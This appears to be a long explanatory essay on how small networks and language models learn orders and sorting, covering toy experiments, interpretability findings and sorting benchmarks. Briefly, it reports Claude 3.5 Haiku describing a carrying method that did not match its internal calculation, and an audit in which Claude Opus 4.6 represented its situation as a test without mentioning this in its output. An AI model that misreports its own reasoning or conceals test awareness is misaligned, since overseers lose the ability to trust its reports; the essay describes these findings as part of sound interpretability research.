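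In Li and colleagues' experiments, architecture strongly influenced which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity algorithms. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they had first been trained on text, and towards the parity algorithm otherwise. Model size made little difference, but two runs of the same model could learn different algorithms just because the training examples came in a different order. Chance also affects sorting, where small differences in the starting weights led to either single-stage or two-stage solutions.

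Earlier training can override these tendencies. Models that Li and colleagues first trained to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, while models first trained to predict sequences with some statistical structure always learned the associative algorithm. Training models first on random sequences had no effect, so extra training alone didn't cause these results.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to use training data to control which solution transformers learned. The task was to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as ) ) ( (, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it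 learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

The researchers used the local learning coefficient, the measure of simplicity from the list-sorting studies. Theory suggests that when two solutions fit the data equally well, training should favour the one with the lower coefficient. They estimated how each training example affected the coefficient of each solution, then added more of the examples that should favour one rule. Both rules reject all the added strings, so the new data were consistent with both.

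They trained 100 networks on each version of the data and measured how often the networks rejected the omitted strings.

| Training data | Average rejection rate |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 31.0% |
| With strings that are nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end | 0.4% |
| With strings that have nearly equal counts but are badly nested | 49.7% |

As intended, the first change raised the coefficient of the nesting solution, barely changed that of the counting solution, and made every network learn to count. The second change shifted the networks towards nesting, but not for the reason the researchers had planned. They meant to make counting more complex, but the change lowered the coefficient of both solutions, more so for nesting.

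Both results may have a simpler explanation. In the first kind of string, the nesting fails only at the end, where the counts already give the answer. In the second, the counts are nearly equal but the nesting is clearly wrong, so a network that checks nesting has an easier task. The experiment shows that training data can determine which rule a network learns even when both rules fit the data, but it is weaker evidence that the learning coefficient is the reason.

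### Shortcuts that finish the task and shortcuts that don't

Counting brackets fits all the training data, so training error doesn't push a network to learn nesting as well. Parity also lowers the error, but it never identifies the final order by itself, so a network that starts with parity has to add something else and ends up with a mixture. In modular addition, the memorised answers were perfect on the training pairs, and the compact method replaced them only because weight decay penalised memorising more heavily.

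Parity can't help a swap agent, because every swap changes it, but other partial rules can. Swapping item 6 to the right is correct whenever it isn't last, which covers 600 of the 719 unsorted lists of six. Applying the same rule to 5 once 6 is in place raises the total to 696, and then adding 4, 3 and 2 in turn raises it to 714, 718 and 719.

An agent could therefore begin with a heuristic about one symbol and add the others one by one, until its rules amount to a complete token order. Then there would be no sharp line between heuristic and global order, and no sudden change like grokking. Researchers could test this by recording which comparisons an agent gets right during training. If it builds the order this way, it should learn comparisons with 6 first and those between the smallest items last.

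## What carries over to larger models

Language models learn many orders for the same items. Alaska is the largest US state by area, one of the smallest by population and the second alphabetically, and a model that answers questions about all three has to use the right order for each question. A swap agent has only one order and uses it for only one task, so findings about swap agents may not hold for models trained on general text.

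### Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

Some mechanisms found in small networks also appear in large ones. When Geerts and colleagues gave small networks a new order in every input, the networks learned to match a pair and copy its answer. Large language models contain attention heads, called induction heads, that do much the same. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such regularities have become more common as networks have grown and practitioners have settled on similar training methods. They compare networks simple enough to solve mathematically to the hydrogen atom, a special case that builds intuition for harder ones.

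Simon and colleagues expect a good theory of realistic networks to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted" cases. A network that sorts six symbols fits that description. If they are right, large networks may follow regular patterns that toy networks lack.

Spare capacity is another reason to doubt that the findings carry over to larger models. In a one-layer agent with one attention head, a researcher who finds the order score has found most of the mechanism. A model with thousands of heads can do the same job in several places, and ablating one of them may change nothing because other parts compensate. Researchers call this effect self-repair.

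Models trained on general text also learn several procedures at once. Even the small networks of Russin and colleagues could both recall familiar orders and work out new ones from the input when a few orders were common in training but did not dominate it. Training data for language models probably has a similar mixture, so whether a model uses a ranking or local rules may depend on the prompt.

Larger models also give researchers more chances of finding false positives. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce equally plausible explanations of networks with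 random parameters. A swap agent has only one attention head to test, but a test that wrongly flags 1% of heads will flag about 41 in a model with 4,096.

Many researchers have also expected large networks to be hard to interpret because of superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. An early image-recognition network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After some standard improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged, Cammarata could easily interpret at least 99% of that layer's neurons. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, about 90% of the neurons' responses served one main function.

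That estimate depends on how strong a response must be to count, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, understanding individual neurons would not be enough to determine how a model sorts. In Othello-GPT, simple rules described many of the neurons, but researchers still disagreed about whether the network represented the board coherently.

### Evidence for orders inside language models

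Singh looked for number lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, by giving it digits, months and size adjectives one item at a time. Positions along one of the main axes of the model's internal activity correlated with rank at about 0.81 for the digits and 0.41 for the months. Singh places the correlation for the adjectives, which ran from *tiny* to *gigantic*, between those two values in one passage and above both in another.

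The digit result is unlikely to be chance, but the month result could be. With twelve items and a choice of three axes, random positions would reach a correlation of 0.41 nearly half the time. Singh interprets the weak result as a sign that the model represents the calendar as a cycle, since December is next to January. But a clean circle should do better than 0.41. If the twelve months were evenly spaced around a circle in the plane of the two main axes, their correlations with month number along those axes would satisfy

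r₁² + r₂² = 0.63

so at least one of them would have to be 0.56 or higher. Testing for a circle directly would be more informative than the failure to find a line.

Singh also fitted a direction for rank in each domain and found that the three directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer. This suggests that the model has a separate scale for each kind of order and no general direction for "more". The evidence is weak, though, because each direction was fitted to only about a dozen items, each described by more than a thousand numbers. Directions fitted to so little data can be mostly noise, and noisy directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular anyway. A better test would use the direction fitted to the adjectives to predict the order of the digits. As Singh says, all of these results are correlational.

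Geerts and colleagues tested only behaviour. They gave seven language models ordering problems and asked them to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, then to answer with only "yes" or "no". The number line helped more than the circle in every model except the smallest, Gemma 1B. The advantage was largest when the problem's order contradicted real-world knowledge, for example by making a goldfish larger than a whale.

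This shows that the wording of a prompt can affect how well a model infers an order. It doesn't show that the model forms a line internally, because the instruction to imagine a circle "from smallest to largest" is confusing and may have distracted the models.

The evidence from Russin and colleagues is stronger. They asked language models about familiar facts, such as which of two countries has more people, and about invented facts, such as which of two people is taller given a list of comparisons. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between familiar items and fell with the distance between invented ones. Their small networks and human participants had shown the same two patterns.

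The models gave these answers without writing any reasoning, so mistakes in written steps can't explain the fall in accuracy. Russin and colleagues suggest that a model has too few layers to follow a long chain of comparisons in one pass. When they let the models reason in writing, 18 of 19 needed more text for longer chains.

The models' knowledge of real orders also competed with the comparisons they were given. The researchers listed comparisons that reversed a real order and told 22 models to use only those comparisons. They tested each model on five real orders. In 81 of the 110 combinations of model and order, the model did better when the list matched the real order than when it reversed that order. Written reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed lists in 98 of the 110.

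Russin and colleagues intervened in Qwen3-32B to find out what caused these answers. At each mention of a US state, they erased the direction that encoded its population rank. This made direct answers about population worse, but not answers reached through written reasoning. Ablating 32 heads that read the listed comparisons had the opposite effect. The model therefore uses something like an order score for facts learned in training and a separate mechanism for facts in the prompt.

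The causal test covers one model and one order. The erased direction might also encode population, since a state's population and its rank rise together. A swap agent's symbols have no size, so it can encode only their rank. To separate rank from population in a language model, researchers could compare pairs of states that are equally far apart in rank but not in population.

### How rules and an algorithm can coexist

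Studies of arithmetic seem to have produced contradictory findings. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models calculate with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a narrow rule. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* summarises these rules as responding to features such as an operand or result in a certain range, or a particular remainder.

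Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a method of addition that looks much more like an algorithm. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a scale that rises with the number and circles that repeat at intervals such as 10 and 100. They propose that the models add by combining positions on these circles, much like the Clock method in small networks trained on modular addition.

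A third account has elements of both. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, and a parallel path uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match its internal calculation.

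These accounts can all be true because they describe the calculation at different levels. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, but it also marks one position on a circle that repeats every 10. Ten such neurons, one for each final digit, cover the whole circle. Neurons that respond to answers in a certain range can cover the number line in the same way. If the rules together cover every case, the bag of heuristics carries out an algorithm.

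Neither path has to give the exact answer on its own. Suppose the first path estimates that 36 + 59 is about 92. The closest number ending in 5 is 95, which is correct. This works whenever the estimate is within 5 of the true answer. If the estimate is further off, the result will still have the right last digit but be wrong by a multiple of ten. A model that uses this method should therefore make many errors of exactly ten, while gaps in the rules should produce errors that cluster around particular numbers.

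A model may also contain both a general method and separate memorised answers, as the small networks trained on modular addition did for a time. Common sums appear so often in a language model's training data that memorising them may remain useful.

Comparing quantities gives a clearer case of rules that don't add up to the right algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* asked seven language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For the quantities r₁u₁ and r₂u₂, where s(u) is the size of unit u in metres, the answer depends on the sign of

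log(r₁/r₂) + log(s(u₁)/s(u₂))

The first term compares the numerals and the second compares the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the terms are 1.96 and −2 in base-10 logarithms. Their sum is −0.04, which is negative, so 1.2 m is larger. Neither term is enough by itself, but the sign of their sum always gives the right order. A model that added the two accurately would have the correct algorithm.

The researchers then measured how well different cues predicted the strength of a model's preference for one answer. The table gives the share of the variation in this preference that each set of cues explained in Qwen3-4B-Base, for metric lengths. "Nearly equal" means that the longer length was at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

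| Cues | All comparisons | Nearly equal lengths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The correct sum | 69% | 2% |
| Size of the numeral and unit differences | 71% | 6% |
| Direction of the two differences only | 82% | 76% |

The model seems to retain which numeral and which unit is larger, but to lose much of the information about how much larger. Knowing which is larger is enough when both cues favour the same answer. When they conflict, the model may prefer the same side whatever the exact numbers are. For example, if 110 cm is compared with a slightly longer length written in a larger unit, changing it to 130 cm can reverse the correct answer, even though the same numeral and the same unit are still larger.

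The 2% figure exaggerates the failure, because the correct sum hardly varies among nearly equal lengths and so can explain little. But the researchers also intervened on the model's internal activity, and changing the numeral and unit differences shifted its answers more effectively than changing the alternative variables they tested.

This result also makes behaviour weaker evidence of an order score. Accuracy fell sharply as the two quantities became closer, just as it would if the model compared noisy positions on a single scale. A distance effect can therefore come from separate cues, so the erasure experiment in Qwen3-32B is better evidence of a scale than the rising accuracy in 15 models.

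### Copy suppression as a shared part

The closest match between a sorting network and a language model is copy suppression, in which one attention head counteracts another that copies tokens to the output. Both GPT-2 and the sorting network that Urdshals and Urdshals trained on lists with small gaps have such suppressing heads.

The work on GPT-2 found evidence that copy suppression reduces overconfidence, but in the sorting network the suppressing head slightly increases confidence. The GPT-2 work also found evidence that copy suppression contributes to self-repair when researchers ablate other parts of the model.

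A head that only subtracts can increase confidence if it subtracts more from the runner-up than from the right answer. As an invented example, suppose the copying head gives the right answer, 12, a score of 8 and the runner-up, 15, a score of 2. Subtracting 0.6 from the score for 12 and 1.4 from the score for 15 widens the gap from 6 to 6.8. Subtracting 1.6 and 0.4 instead would narrow it to 4.8. Urdshals and Urdshals did not trace how the effect arises in their network.

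The heads are also arranged differently in the two models. In GPT-2, the suppressing head is in a later layer and receives the copied token as part of its input, so it can respond to what the earlier head did. In the sorting network, the two heads run in parallel and neither receives the other's output, so self-repair of the kind proposed for GPT-2 is much less plausible there.

Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that copy suppression calibrates the copying head in both models, reducing confidence when accuracy is low and increasing it when accuracy is high. This is possible, but the explanation fits either outcome, so it needs a further test. One could train sorting networks on lists with some wrong answers, so that high confidence is no longer justified, and check whether the suppressing head starts to reduce confidence. For now, the sorting network is useful for recognizing such a head in a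 larger model, but much less useful for determining its purpose.

### Sorting directly, with written reasoning and with code

*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) gave seven language models lists of 2 to 256 numbers or words and told them to return only the sorted list. Two of the models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-r1, reasoned before answering.

The benchmark measures order by the share of all pairs that are inversions and the share of neighbouring pairs that are descents, which match the terms used for the swap task. The order score in the results is 1 minus the average of these two shares, so a random arrangement scores about 0.5.

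Averaging the rates of inversions and descents into one score hides the difference between global and local errors. Suppose a model sorts each half of a list of 256 correctly but puts the half with the larger numbers first. About 50% of all pairs are inversions, but only one pair of neighbours is a descent. Suppose a second model swaps the first and second items of the sorted list, the third and fourth, and so on. About 50% of neighbouring pairs are now descents, but only 0.4% of all pairs are inversions. Both lists score 0.747, although the first model would have failed to combine the halves correctly and the second would have failed at close comparisons. Publishing the two measurements separately would show which kind of failure is more common.

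The models often had more trouble preserving the items than ordering them. Llama 3.1 scored 0.915 for order across all tasks but only 0.716 for faithfulness, which measures whether the output has the same items as the input. The models left items out and added new ones, especially in long lists. A swap agent can't make this mistake because the environment moves the items. List-writing networks can, but they work with at most a few hundred symbols, so there are far fewer possible errors.

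The best model, o3-mini, scored 0.990 for order and 0.965 for faithfulness. Its most revealing failure was on number words, which the models had to sort alphabetically. It often converted the words to integers and returned those in numerical order, so the list was correctly ordered but contained the wrong items. The model had learned both orders for these words but used the numerical one. Models that didn't reason first avoided this error.

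*SortBench* can't show how much reasoning helps, because o3-mini and GPT-4o differ in other ways too, and DeepSeek-r1, which also reasons, came last. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) compares the same model with and without reasoning, on a task that requires selecting items and then putting them in order. On the harder selection criterion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet selected correctly for 2 of 100 lists without written reasoning and 98 with it. GPT-5 got all 100 right. These figures measure only the selection step, so they are weak evidence about sorting itself.

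*SortBench* seems to have no successor for the models of 2026, and its scores are probably a poor guide to what those models can do. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A new benchmark would have to separately test three ways of sorting.

| How the model sorts | What it has to do | What a correct list leaves open |
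| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly | Find each next item without intermediate notes | Whether it searches, counts or uses stored ranks |
| With written reasoning | Choose a procedure and carry it out in text | Whether the written steps produced the answer |
| By running code | Copy the list and specify the right order | Whether it could compare the items itself |

Direct sorting is closest to what the list-writing networks do. Written reasoning records each intermediate list, as the environment does in the swap task. Code moves the comparisons outside the model. A model that runs Python's sorting function on number words still has to determine whether the user wants alphabetical or numerical order, but it doesn't need an order score for the words. In some of Herbold's trials, the summary of o3-mini's reasoning included a remark that using this function would be more convenient.

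### What to take from small networks

The methods and warnings carry over best. Untrained networks are a useful baseline at any size, and interventions give stronger evidence than probes in large models for the same reasons as in small ones. Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, testing it against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. This is easy to practise on sorting networks because the alternatives are simple to write down.

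The warning that a mechanism may depend on the random seed is hard to act on in large models. Researchers can train hundreds of small networks to check for this, but a company usually trains a large model once. Researchers who find a circuit in that model can't easily tell whether a second training run would have produced the same one.

Some parts of small networks also appear in larger models, such as order scores, match-and-copy heads, circular representations of numbers and copy suppression. Finding one in a small network gives researchers something specific to look for in a large one, but they have to establish its purpose again there, as copy suppression shows.

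Whole circuits are much less likely to transfer. The swap agent's circuit relies on a single layer and on lists that always contain the same items, whereas a language model has many layers and receives lists with different items. Sorting by neighbour swaps is also impractical for a language model that has to write out its steps. A random list of 256 items needs an average of 16,320 neighbour swaps, and copying the list after each one would mean writing about four million items. Merging short sorted lists into longer ones would mean writing only 2,048 items over eight rounds.

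Claims about scale are the hardest to transfer. Bhalla and colleagues varied only the width of a one-layer network on a fixed task, whereas larger language models usually also have more layers, heads and training data. Geerts and colleagues found that the advantage of the number line over the circle grew with size among the Gemma models, but that could be because the larger models understood the instruction better. Even among sorting networks, extra width affected swap agents and list-writers differently. The result for swap agents is therefore no reason to expect larger language models to have more global representations.

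The aims of research on large models have also changed. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's unspoken reasoning and investigating why it misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's team in December 2025, describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

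This weakens the argument that small circuits in toy models would be the first pieces of a complete explanation of large ones. It strengthens the case for using toy models to test new tools, which need testing on systems whose workings researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, in which one copy of a language model learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

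The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the descriptions to be true. Sorting could be used to check them. The tool only works on language models, so researchers would first have to train a language model on the swap task, using invented words with a secret order. They could then use interventions to find out whether the model compares neighbours with an order score or a table of pairs. If the model used a table but the tool described a ranking, they would know the description was wrong.
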